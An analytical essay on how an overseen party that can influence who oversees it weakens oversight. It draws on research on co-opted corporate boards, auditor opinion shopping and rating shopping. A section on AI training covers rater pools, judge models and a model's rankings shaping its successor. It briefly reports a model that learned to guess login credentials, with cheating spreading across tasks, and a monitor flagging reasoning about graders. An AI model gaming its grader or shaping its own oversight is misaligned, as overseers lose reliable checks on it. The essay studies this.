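# When the overseen party can influence who oversees it

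## How influence over the choice of overseer weakens oversight

An overseer is a person, body or system that checks another party's conduct and whose verdict has consequences for that party. The party being checked, which may be a person, firm or AI system, is the overseen party. For example, a board of directors oversees a chief executive, an auditor oversees a company's accounts, and the people who score a chatbot's answers oversee the chatbot, since its developer uses their scores to change how it behaves. Oversight can fail because the overseer lacks time, skill or information. Even when the overseer is capable, it can also fail because the overseen party had a say in choosing the overseer.

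Suppose a chief executive has run a company for nine years and suggested most of the directors who joined its board in that time. The board can still dismiss the executive or cut their pay, and every director may take that duty seriously. But the executive probably did not suggest the candidates who seemed most eager to use those powers.

This can happen in AI training without any scheming. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train future versions of Claude. The current model thus does part of the judging of the next one, even though nobody asked it to pick an overseer. If the current model undervalues something, its rankings will tend to pass that on.

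### The levers

An overseen party can influence who checks it in at least six ways:

- Appointment: it names the overseer, or draws up the shortlist from which someone else picks. Six AI companies hold this power under an agreement with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
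- Payment and renewal: it pays the fee and decides whether there will be another engagement. Where the overseen party both hires and pays its assessor, as companies do with their auditors, the arrangement is a client-pays model.
- Choice between rival overseers: several qualified assessors exist, and the overseen party decides whose verdict will count. Seeking out or switching to the one likely to give the more favourable verdict is opinion shopping.
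- Dismissal: it can remove an overseer, or persuade someone else to.
- The make-up of the pool: it affects who is available to serve, without picking any individual. A chatbot whose manner drives some users away has changed the group of people left to rate it.
- Supplying the evaluator: it builds the measuring instrument, lends the staff or, as with Claude's rankings, provides the judge.

A company that appoints its auditor usually also pays it and can decline to renew its contract. When an audit turns out to have been compromised, it is therefore hard to tell which of these powers was responsible.

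An overseen party that can influence who oversees it may end up with the most lenient overseer available, even when the test is sound and every available overseer is honest. This differs from two similar problems, which need different remedies. One is bribing or persuading an overseer who is already in place, and the other is gaming a fixed test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes an example of the second. Some training tasks in which the model operated a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related cheating then spread to other tasks. Anthropic audited those tasks and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. A remedy like this doesn't help when the problem is the choice of overseer, because the test has no fault to correct.

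Tom McGuire, a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, put both options in one sentence, which Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) quote in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. A bank that disagreed with Moody's about a rating could adjust the numbers, he said, or it could "try its luck with a competitor". Adjusting the numbers is gaming the test, and going to the competitor is choosing the overseer. (The line to bribery is less clean. A fee that stops after an unwelcome verdict works a good deal like a bribe, except that it is lawful and everyone can see it.)

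### Selection and incentives

Influence over the choice of overseer makes oversight more lenient in two ways. Under the selection effect, the overseen party picks or keeps overseers who are already lenient, so no individual overseer has to change. Under the incentive effect, individual overseers grow more lenient because their job, fee or access depends on the party they check.

The selection effect can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Honest overseers differ in how hard they look and in how serious a problem must be before they report it. A client who meets three auditors and prefers the one who "understands the business" may sincerely believe that the other two are pedantic. Skreta and Veldkamp demonstrate the effect formally in a model of credit ratings. Each agency produces an unbiased estimate of an asset's true quality, but the issuer sees several estimates and discloses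 only the most favourable, so the ratings that reach investors are too high on average.

The size of the upward bias depends on how far the agencies disagree. They rate simple assets similarly, so an issuer gains little by shopping for the highest rating, but it gains more when assets are complex and the ratings spread out. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so that arrangement alone could not explain a bias that appeared decades later. They argue that assets had by then become complex enough for shopping to inflate ratings. In their model, more competition between agencies makes the bias worse.

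A small calculation gives a sense of the size. Suppose auditors' detection rates, meaning the share of faults each would find and report, are spread evenly between 50% and 90%. A client who picks at random gets 70% on average. Now let the client look at n candidates and hire the most lenient. On average, n random points cut a range into n + 1 gaps of equal width, and the lowest point sits one gap above the bottom. The range here is 0.4 wide, so expected detection is

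0.5 + 0.4/(n + 1).

On average, the most lenient candidate's detection rate is 70% with one candidate, 60% with three, and 54% with nine. Detection cannot fall below 50% however many candidates the client sees, so the largest possible drop is 20 points, and a choice among just three already lowers detection by half that amount. The width of the range matters as much as the number of candidates. If the same auditors all fell between 68% and 72%, hiring the most lenient of nine would reduce detection by 1.6 points instead of 16. This narrower range corresponds to Skreta and Veldkamp's simple assets.

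This example assumes that the client can tell in advance who is lenient, which is often doubtful. In a second example, clients know nothing in advance about how lenient any auditor is. Half of all auditors report 80% of faults and the other half report 20%. Each client has one fault a year. After an adverse report, the client dismisses its auditor and hires another at random from a large pool.

A strict auditor loses the client in 80% of years, and half of the replacements are lenient, so in any year 40% of clients with a strict auditor move to a lenient one. A lenient auditor loses the client in 20% of years, and half of those replacements are strict, so 10% of clients move the other way. The two flows balance when

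0.4 × (share strict) = 0.1 × (share lenient),

which happens when 20% of serving auditors are strict. Average detection is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%, down from the 50% that random assignment would give. It gets there quickly: 50% in the first year, 41% in the second, 36.5% in the third. Another way to see the result is through tenure. Strict and lenient auditors win new clients equally often, but the strict ones last 1.25 years on average and the lenient ones five.

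Nobody in this example lies, and the clients may sincerely believe that each auditor they dismissed was wrong. Half of the qualified auditors remain strict throughout, so a regulator who tested the profession's standards would find nothing wrong. Worse, someone who read only the reports would see adverse findings fall from 50 to 32 per hundred clients a year and could easily conclude that companies had improved, even though the number of faults has not changed. Discovering this requires a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement that tests whether the overseer's report was accurate.

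With the same numbers, the incentive effect begins once auditors notice that strictness reduces their income. An auditor who reports 80% of faults keeps each client a quarter as long as one who reports 20%, so at equal yearly fees the stricter auditor earns a quarter as much per client. If every strict auditor responded by reporting only 20% of faults, detection would fall from 32% to 20%.

Selection and incentives produce different evidence and call for different remedies. Selection changes who serves as overseer but leaves each overseer's own record unchanged, while incentives make the same overseer more lenient with a client it fears losing. Professional training and codes of ethics might help an auditor resist that pressure, but they would do little about a client who tries equally ethical auditors until one of them finds nothing wrong.

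### Who guards the guardians

Economists treat arrangements of this kind as principal–agent problems, in which a principal wants an agent to do something but cannot see everything the agent does. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) adds a supervisor between the two and examines what happens when the supervisor and the agent can collude.

His running example is a workshop where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that pieces arrive, so a production engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty ones and reports to the owner. If the owner can observe every payment between the parties, he can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a wage that does not depend on the report. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can reward the worker according to the engineer's count.

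Hidden payments from the worker to the engineer undo this. The owner wants to pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults, so the worker can gain by paying the engineer to under-report. In this simplified version, the engineer is useless and the owner would do better not to hire one. Tirole notes that this extreme result is specific to the example. If the owner can observe an outcome correlated with true quality, tying the engineer's pay to it recovers some of the information. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, later added a variant in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look, so there is no finding to misreport.

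The hidden rewards are usually favours rather than cash. Tirole's examples include workers who spare a foreman trouble on the shop floor and defence contractors who give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Such favours depend on trust, which takes time to build, so he expects collusion to be easier the longer supervisor and agent work together. Organisations that rotate supervisors, or bring in outside consultants for a single job, give up some knowledge of the business to prevent collusion.

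In Tirole's model, the principal hires the supervisor, and the agent can try to influence the supervisor only afterwards. If the agent does the hiring instead, no hidden payment is necessary, because the openly paid fee can itself reward a favorable report. A flat wage also stops solving the problem, because the supervisor still loses it if the agent ends the contract. Nor does a flat wage prevent biased selection, since a worker who can choose among three honest engineers on flat wages is still better off with the one who samples least.

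The natural response is to appoint someone to check the supervisor, which raises Tirole's question, "Who will take care of the caretakers?" The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up an older form of that question, from the Roman satirist Juvenal, in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He observed that if guards need guards, the second set needs a third, and so on until no guards are left. He gave several ways to stop this regress. Some people in authority, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and the power or standing to restrain those below them. He thought such people exist, though they may be rare. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Officials may also act against corruption out of ambition, as in a sting operation against bribe-takers that advanced the careers of the officials who ran it. Finally,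 a finite number of guards can watch one another in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2, and guard 1 watching guard 3.

Each of these solutions depends on who chooses the overseers. Hurwicz remarks that well-functioning societies try to pick their judges and rulers from among the intervenors. An overseen party choosing from the same people has reason to pick someone who is not an intervenor, and if intervenors are rare, it can easily avoid them. The circle of guards has the same weakness. If guard 1 appoints guard 2, oversight of guard 1 weakens, whatever the other guards do.

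The main argument against taking the choice away from the overseen party is that this party often knows best which overseers are competent. A chief executive knows which candidates for the board understand the industry. An AI developer knows which outside testers can run a difficult evaluation. Tirole notes that the agent is better placed than the principal to see what the supervisor has found, because the agent knows its own effort. The overseen party can use such knowledge to choose a strict overseer or a lenient one. In the first auditing example, a client who wanted the strictest of three candidates would get 80% detection on average, against 60% for a client who wanted the most lenient and 70% for an outsider who didn't know how strict each candidate was.

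An outside body that knows less than the client about the candidates may appoint a worse auditor. Suppose some candidates are so unqualified that they would find nothing. The client recognises and avoids them, then hires the most lenient of three competent auditors, who finds 60% of the problems. An outside body cannot recognise them and appoints at random. Once more than one candidate in seven is unqualified, random appointment finds less than 60% on average, and the client's self-serving choice does better. This assumes that the client wants a competent auditor, perhaps because investors would see through a hopeless one. A client who wanted only a clean report would hire an unqualified candidate. Skreta and Veldkamp raise a related worry about who pays. If investors rather than issuers commissioned ratings, the bias would shrink, but the market for the information could collapse.

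### How people and models judge AI systems

AI oversight covers two parties, the developer and the AI model. Auditors, regulators and outside testers oversee the developer. The model's overseers are mostly people and other models that score what it writes.

Developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn those scores into behaviour. In the procedure that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a language model writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model is there to save money. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it stands in for the raters, so the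 developer need not ask a person about every answer.

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r and r′, the probability that a person prefers the first is

e^r / (e^r + e^r′).

Equal scores mean that people prefer each answer half the time. A lead of one point means that they prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

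The scores therefore describe the preferences of the rater pool, the people whose judgements a developer uses to train or score the system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Choosing different raters can change the scores only if raters differ in this way. Suppose half the raters choose a flattering answer over a blunt one 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time. Overall the two answers tie, and the reward model should score them equally. If the first group grows to 80% of the pool, the flattering answer wins 68% of comparisons and gains a lead of about 0.75 points, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Developers influence the pool through ordinary purchasing decisions. Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers from data-work platforms to select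 preferred answers, and it chooses which platforms to work with.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers now leave much of the scoring to judge models, which are AI models that score their own outputs or those of another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge may score a single answer, for example from 1 to 10; pick the better of two answers; or grade an answer against a reference solution, which helps when the judge's knowledge of the facts is unreliable. The judge follows written instructions on what to look for. Judge models also help to monitor training. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to flag transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about how its work would be graded even though the task had not mentioned a grader.

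Judge models also need checking, and human preferences remain an important reference for this, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several larger models matched human judgements well on basic quality and security tasks. The best reached an F1 score of about 96%, where 100% would mean no false alarms or misses. Second-level judges, added to check the first, were largely ineffective in the same evaluation, so for now another layer of models does not solve the problem of checking the judge.

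## Executives who help choose their own directors

### What boards do and who fills their seats

The shareholders of a large company are too many and too scattered to supervise it themselves, so they elect a board of directors to do it. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay, advises them on major decisions and can dismiss them, as OpenAI's board briefly did in November 2023. Some directors are company executives and the rest come from outside. An outsider generally counts as independent if they have no significant business, employment or family tie to the company. Researchers use the term "grey directors" for outsiders who have such ties, like the company's lawyer.

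Shareholders formally choose the board, but the company usually puts forward one candidate per seat and shareholders almost always elect the whole slate. A nominating committee, a small group of directors, normally draws up the slate, so it effectively chooses the board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, found that in 1998 about 54% of the US companies they studied either had the chief executive on this committee or had no such committee. By 2010 the figure was 1.9%, because new stock exchange rules had taken executives off the committee.

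An executive who has left the committee can still suggest candidates to it. Since 2003, US companies have had to disclose who recommended each new independent director, but Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, found no such disclosure for 74% of them. Companies that did name a source named a search firm in 44% of cases, a sitting independent director in 30%, and the chief executive or another executive in 20%. The true share for executives could well be higher, since companies have more reason not to disclose the source when their chief executive proposed the candidate.

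### How good results buy a weaker board

If executives have this much influence, it is puzzling that boards ever dismiss them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explain these dismissals with a model in which the executive and the board bargain over the board's independence, among other things.

The model runs as follows:

1. The company produces a first set of results under its current chief executive. The directors use them to update their estimate of the executive's ability.
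2. If the estimate is low, the board hires a replacement. If it is high, the executive is hard to replace and can bargain over both salary and who fills vacant board seats.
3. The board decides whether to investigate the executive's ability further. This takes effort, and a more independent board is more willing to make it.
4. The board keeps or replaces the executive in light of what it has learned, and the company earns its final profits, which tend to be higher under an abler executive.

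An executive who already has the job can only lose from the investigation in step 3, so a successful one will want a board that is less inclined to carry it out. The board would agree to this instead of simply paying more because directors think their current composition is about right. They lose very little by moving slightly away from it, while each extra dollar of salary costs them a full dollar.

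Suppose the executive values each friendlier director as much as $60,000 in pay. The first appointment costs the board the equivalent of $10,000, and each later one costs $20,000 more than the one before, because it moves the board further from the mix it wants. An executive strong enough to demand $180,000 in extra benefits can get all of it from three appointments, which cost the board $10,000 + $30,000 + $50,000 = $90,000. A fourth would cost the board $70,000 but be worth only $60,000 to the executive, so the board would rather meet any further demands in cash. A successful executive therefore gets a weaker board first, and then higher pay.

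Nobody in the model breaks a rule, and the board may be right to make the trade. An executive who performs badly has nothing to bargain with and faces a board that is still independent, so some boards do dismiss their executives.

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested these predictions on records of US companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. The changes were mostly in the predicted direction. The independent share of the board rose when a new executive arrived and then declined over the executive's tenure, faster after strong results. But the decline averaged only 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a ten-person board would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with one who was not independent. A company's initial board composition predicted its board composition 30 years later far better than the executive's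 tenure did.

In Coles and colleagues' data, about 69% of the board was independent however long the executive had served. This could mean that bargaining over boards hardly matters, or that the formal label "independent" misses most of what changes. The longer an executive served, the more the independent directors who predated the executive were replaced by independent directors who joined during the executive's tenure.

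### What executives get from directors who arrive after them

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied US companies in the mid-1990s, when many executives still took part openly in nominations. Companies appointed fewer independent directors and more grey ones when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no committee. Share prices also responded less favourably when these companies appointed an independent director. Investors seem to have valued independent directors less when the executive had helped to pick them. One possible reason is that these appointees more often sat on many other boards, which would leave them less time for each.

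It is usually hard to know what directors thought of management before they joined, but stock analysts leave a record of their opinions. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studies analysts at banks and brokers who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. Of these analysts' recommendations, 82% were "buy" or "strong buy", against 57% for other analysts. They had also been worse at their jobs than their peers, so better judgment of companies does not explain their optimism. The companies that hired them were more likely to have managers on the nominating committee. Analysts are a small and atypical group of directors, but they provide unusually direct evidence of the selection effect because their leniency came before their appointment.

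Coles and colleagues studied a much broader group, the roughly 1,500 companies in the main S&P share indices, from 1996 to 2010. They measured co-option, which is the share of a board's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive / all directors.

Co-option averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32. It counts the directors whom the executive had an opportunity to influence, whether or not the executive picked them.

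Boards generally dismiss executives more often after poor share returns, but this link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, and it nearly vanished on fully co-opted boards. Even so, co-opted boards had more forced departures than other boards when returns were average. The measure of dismissal is crude. Companies often describe a firing as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced.

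Executive pay was 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year, for each additional standard deviation of co-option. The executive's wealth did not become more closely tied to the share price, so the extra pay was not compensation for extra risk. Companies with more co-opted boards also invested about 3% more in buildings and equipment, but this result disappeared when Coles and colleagues controlled for industry instead of for each company.

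Formal independence made little difference. Independent directors who joined after the executive were associated with the same weak link between returns and dismissal, and with higher executive pay, while those who were already on the board were associated with a stronger link and lower pay. The average board had about equal numbers of each, so it is unsurprising that earlier studies, which counted them together, found mixed results on whether independent directors help.

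More recent studies have looked for co-option's effects elsewhere:

- Miah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-opted Boards and Anti-Takeover Provisions in US Firms*, examined rules that make it harder for an outside buyer to take over a company and replace its management. They used 5,585 annual observations of US companies from 2012 to 2022. Companies with co-opted boards had 0.8% more of these provisions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025), a summary by three members of the team.
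- Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, analysed 9,620 annual reports from 1,076 US companies. Reports were harder to read where co-option was higher, mainly at companies with less able managers.
- Co-option also goes with weaker environmental performance and fewer diversity programmes, according to *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025). Independent directors who predated the executive went with better performance.

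The takeover result matters most because the threat of a takeover is a form of oversight. A co-opted board that blocks takeovers therefore protects the executive from outside oversight as well as the board's own. But causation could also run the other way, since an executive protected by takeover defences will probably stay longer, and co-option rises with time in office. The effects are also small. In the study of annual reports, reports were only 0.023 standard deviations less readable for each standard deviation increase in co-option. And because these studies use the same measure and overlapping sets of US companies, they don't fully independently confirm one another.

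### Why independent directors go easy

The analysts show that executives and boards can choose sympathetic directors. Executives may also favour people who share their views or social circles, neither of which disqualifies a director from being independent.

Once in place, directors also have incentives to go along with the executive. A director who annoys the executive may be left off the next slate of nominees. Levit and Malenko, in a theory of the market for board seats, point out that companies invite directors partly on the basis of reputation, and that what counts as a good reputation depends on who controls nominations. Where managers control them, a director who wants seats on other boards has reason to avoid becoming known as a troublemaker.

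Miah and colleagues found that co-opted directors were more likely to adopt takeover defences the longer they had served, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Selection alone would make directors lenient from their first day, so something probably also changes after they are appointed. They may become more loyal to the executives, or favours may become easier to trade as a supervisor and agent spend more time together, as Tirole expected.

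### Or are these just better executives?

A more innocent explanation could account for much of this. Able executives last longer, so more directors join during their tenure. They also need less monitoring. A board that has watched an executive succeed for ten years should attribute one bad year mostly to bad luck, whereas it would learn much more about a newcomer from the same result. Even a board perfectly loyal to shareholders would then show high co-option and a weak link between returns and dismissal.

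Coles and colleagues tried to rule out this innocent explanation by removing the part of co-option that the executive's time in office could predict. Most of the results survived, but the dismissal result was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant in one version that also let other features of governance affect dismissals. When they dropped co-option and used only time in office, they got a dismissal result similar to the original one, but time in office did not predict higher pay. The innocent explanation could therefore account for a good part of the dismissal result, but it explains the pay result less well.

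New stock exchange rules allowed a better test because they increased co-option for reasons unrelated to the executive's ability. From 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ moved to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive.

Coles and colleagues compared these companies with those that already complied, and tried to separate the effect of co-option from the other effects of the reforms. More co-option still led to higher pay and weakened the link between returns and dismissal, though the dismissal result was only marginally significant. The investment result was no longer distinguishable from zero. I trust the direction of the pay result more than its size.

 

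Taken literally, the estimate implies that pay would more than double as a board went from having no co-opted directors to having nothing else.

Graham and colleagues studied chief executives who died in office. Share returns were about 3% higher after the deaths of powerful executives, such as long-serving ones who also chaired the board, than after those of less powerful ones. If the powerful executives had owed their position to ability, investors should have regarded their deaths as especially bad news. Some of them may have been excellent once and stayed too long, but in that case their boards had failed to replace them.

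### Taking executives off the nominating committee

US regulators approved the exchange rules in late 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the rules took effect in 2004 and 2005. They require a majority of the board to be independent and allow only independent directors on the nominating committee, the compensation committee and the audit committee, which deals with the company's auditor. NASDAQ lets the independent directors handle nominations and pay without a committee. Companies with a controlling shareholder are exempt from most of the requirements.

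Guo and Masulis (2019), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, tested whether this changed how boards treat failing executives. They compared how dismissals responded to performance, before and after the rules, at companies that had to change and at similar companies that already complied. Many companies already had an independent board but not an independent nominating committee, so they could study the committee separately. When these companies made the committee fully independent, dismissals became significantly more responsive to poor performance. The effect was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Changing the audit and compensation committees had no significant effect on dismissals, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects a stricter climate after the scandals.

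This result can be reconciled with that of Coles and colleagues, who used the same reform to show the harm from co-option. Guo and Masulis measured the overall effect of the rules, while Coles and colleagues tried to isolate one side effect, that the new independent directors joined under the executive they were supposed to check. The rules could have improved oversight on balance, but by less than if someone other than that executive had filled the new seats.

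The effect on pay is more disputed. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure*, found that pay fell significantly at the companies that the rules affected most, especially those with no large outside investor on the board. Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, put the estimated drop at 17% and traced 74% of it to two of the 865 companies. They also found that requiring an independent compensation committee increased pay.

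Higher pay need not mean that the committee failed. Hermalin (2005), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, argues that executives who face stricter boards work harder and have less secure jobs, and want more money in return. This makes pay a poor measure of whether the rules worked, and dismissals after bad results a better one. (It does not rescue co-opted boards, whose executives had higher pay without a closer link between performance and dismissal.)

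Executives could also respond to the rules by seeking power elsewhere. Hermalin and Weisbach had predicted something like this, because a rule about board composition doesn't reduce a successful executive's bargaining power. In data from after 2002, Graham and colleagues no longer found that board independence declined over an executive's tenure, but long-serving executives became more likely to chair the board as well. Kim and Lu, in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, found that affected chief executives filled more of the senior management team with former colleagues and people they had hired or promoted. The most pessimistic view is that companies rearrange their governance and end up with the same amount of control as before, which Kay and Vojtech (2015) call the reoptimization hypothesis in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*.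 Guo and Masulis's results suggest that the offset was incomplete, at least for dismissals.

### Directors whom minority shareholders elect

Independent nominating committees help less where one family or investor controls most of the votes. That shareholder most needs checking, yet can vote out even independent directors. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue that at least some directors in such companies should depend on the other investors for their seats.

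Italy fills the boards of listed companies from competing lists of candidates. At least one seat goes to the most successful list that has no connection to the winning one, so minority shareholders can choose their own candidate instead of approving someone else's. But investors must hold a minimum stake to submit a list, and if no minority investors submit one, the board has no minority director.

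Israel requires public companies to have at least two external directors. Electing one normally takes a majority of the votes cast by shareholders other than the controller, as well as an overall majority. This gives the minority a veto, but the company usually proposes the candidate, so the controller can look for the most accommodating person the minority will accept. The minority has more power over reappointment. Since 2011, a shareholder with as little as 1% of the votes has been able to propose an external director for another term, and the minority can keep that director over the controller's objection, so a director who has been strict has less to fear at renewal.

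Minority shareholders also have to use these powers. Hamdani and Yafeh (2013), in *Institutional Investors as Minority Shareholders*, studied how Israeli pension and investment funds voted. The funds rarely opposed insiders' proposals, even where the law let the minority block them. Funds with potential conflicts of interest were more likely to side with the insiders. The evidence on whether minority-elected directors change what companies do is thinner than the American evidence on nominating committees.

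### The case for friendlier boards

Adams and Ferreira (2007) argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that a stricter board can be a worse one, because boards advise executives as well as monitor them and depend on them for information in both roles. An executive who shares more gets better advice but also gives the board more grounds to interfere. If the board is too strict, the executive tells it less, and it advises and monitors less well.

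Suppose good advice is worth 2 units to the executive, and having the board overrule a favoured project costs the executive 5. If an informed board would overrule the project with probability p, the executive gains from sharing information only when

5p < 2, or p < 0.4.

The executive tells the board about the project if it would step in 30% of the time, but not if it would step in 60% of the time. Shareholders could reasonably prefer the first board, because it can improve the project and sometimes stop it. Adams and Ferreira also apply their reasoning to two-tier systems, in which one body advises and another monitors. Separating the jobs should ease the problem, provided what the executive tells the advisers doesn't go straight to the monitors.

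Almazan and Suarez (2003), in *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures*, give a different reason to limit a board's power. An executive may put years of effort into something that pays off only at this company. A strong board can then use the threat of dismissal to bargain away the executive's reward, and an executive who foresees this will make less effort. Coles and colleagues report some preliminary support. At companies where such investment probably matters most, higher co-option was associated with higher market value relative to assets. Graham and colleagues found that when companies hired a chief executive from outside, the board's independence fell at first, perhaps because a newcomer needs advice from people who know the business.

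Fracassi and Tate (2012), however, found in *External Networking* that ties between directors and the chief executive reduced company value, particularly where other checks were weak. They used directors' deaths and retirements to see what happened when such ties changed. They acknowledge that a powerful executive may bring in connected directors for good reasons, such as cheaper searches or better knowledge of the candidates.

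Even when a friendly board is best, that doesn't mean the executive should choose it. In the example above, shareholders want the strictest board that the executive will still talk to. That board would overrule the project just under 40% of the time, while the executive would prefer one that never overrules it.

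## Auditors and rating agencies paid by those they assess

Boards also help to choose the company's auditor, the outside accounting firm that checks its published accounts. US law has required listed companies to be audited since the 1930s, but it left them to hire and pay the auditor. Companies that issue bonds likewise pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate how likely they are to repay. Investors rely on both the audits and the ratings but are usually not party to the contracts. Many outside evaluators of AI models also work under contracts with the developer.

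### What the client can withhold

Under the client-pays model, money can affect a verdict through the fee for the current job, the hope of renewal, and contracts for other work.

A fee that the client owes whatever the verdict puts little pressure on the assessor. The pressure comes from what the client can still withhold. Suppose an audit earns an accounting firm $200,000 in profit a year and would probably continue for another ten years, and that the firm also earns $500,000 a year from consulting for the same client. An unfavourable opinion raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points. Ignoring interest, the expected cost to the firm is

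0.2 × 10 × $200,000 = $400,000

in lost audits, and another $1 million in lost consulting.

An auditor that sets a low fee to win a client can also become dependent on keeping that client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how accounting firms offer an initial discount and expect to recover it later through higher fees or other services, which they can do only if the client stays. There is some evidence that auditors who discount in this way give in to clients more readily.

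By the end of the 1990s, side contracts were worth more to the major accounting firms than audits. In 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. Auditors also often took jobs with their clients, which could give them a personal reason to stay on good terms. These rewards resemble the favours in Tirole's workshop, except that they are mostly legal and the client doesn't have to hide them.

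### Do companies shop for audit opinions?

Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but that doesn't prove changing helps them. US researchers in the 1990s compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one. The new opinions were generally no more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, compared the opinion a company could expect after switching auditors with the one its old auditor would have given that same year, rather than with the previous year's opinion. Suppose a declining company's auditor had a 50% chance of issuing an unfavourable opinion last year. This year the same auditor would have an 80% chance, and a new one would have a 60% chance. Switching lowers the company's risk by 20 points, although a comparison with last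 year would show a 10-point rise and suggest that opinion-shopping had failed.

Nobody observes that 80%, so Lennox had to estimate it. Using data on UK companies that changed auditors and others that kept theirs, he predicted how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one. This gave him an estimate of what would have happened if the company had made the opposite decision. Companies tended to choose the option with the lower predicted risk, and the result was highly significant. It disappeared when he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, as the earlier research had done.

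*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to US companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came later in the reporting year than others. The companies may have waited to see what their auditor would conclude, or may have wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

The 17% estimate depends on how well the model predicts opinions that auditors never wrote. It could be too high or too low if the companies that switched differed from the rest in ways the data missed. It also implies that most dismissals had other motives, some of them good. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* summarises a study of companies that moved to a different office of the same audit firm. These companies tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise,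 and they seemed to want better information more than they wanted to hide bad news.

*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to a long series of Spanish data. Companies there successfully shopped for opinions by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm. Earlier research on China found shopping between partners as well, so the opportunities seem to depend on the national market.

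### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore and colleagues argue that an auditor's relationship with the client slants the auditor's conclusions, and that most auditors sincerely believe those conclusions. In their view, auditors who find a problem and decide to hide it are the exception.

Psychological research offers an explanation of how being paid by a client can bias an auditor's judgment. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, which is relevant because auditors approve or reject figures that the client has prepared.

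Small concessions can also build up over several years. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean questioning the previous year's decision. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up what they did before.

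*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe what they say. Participants' affiliation with an interested party influenced their private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. An experiment cannot reproduce years of professional training, but the paper cites other research in which auditors showed similar biases.

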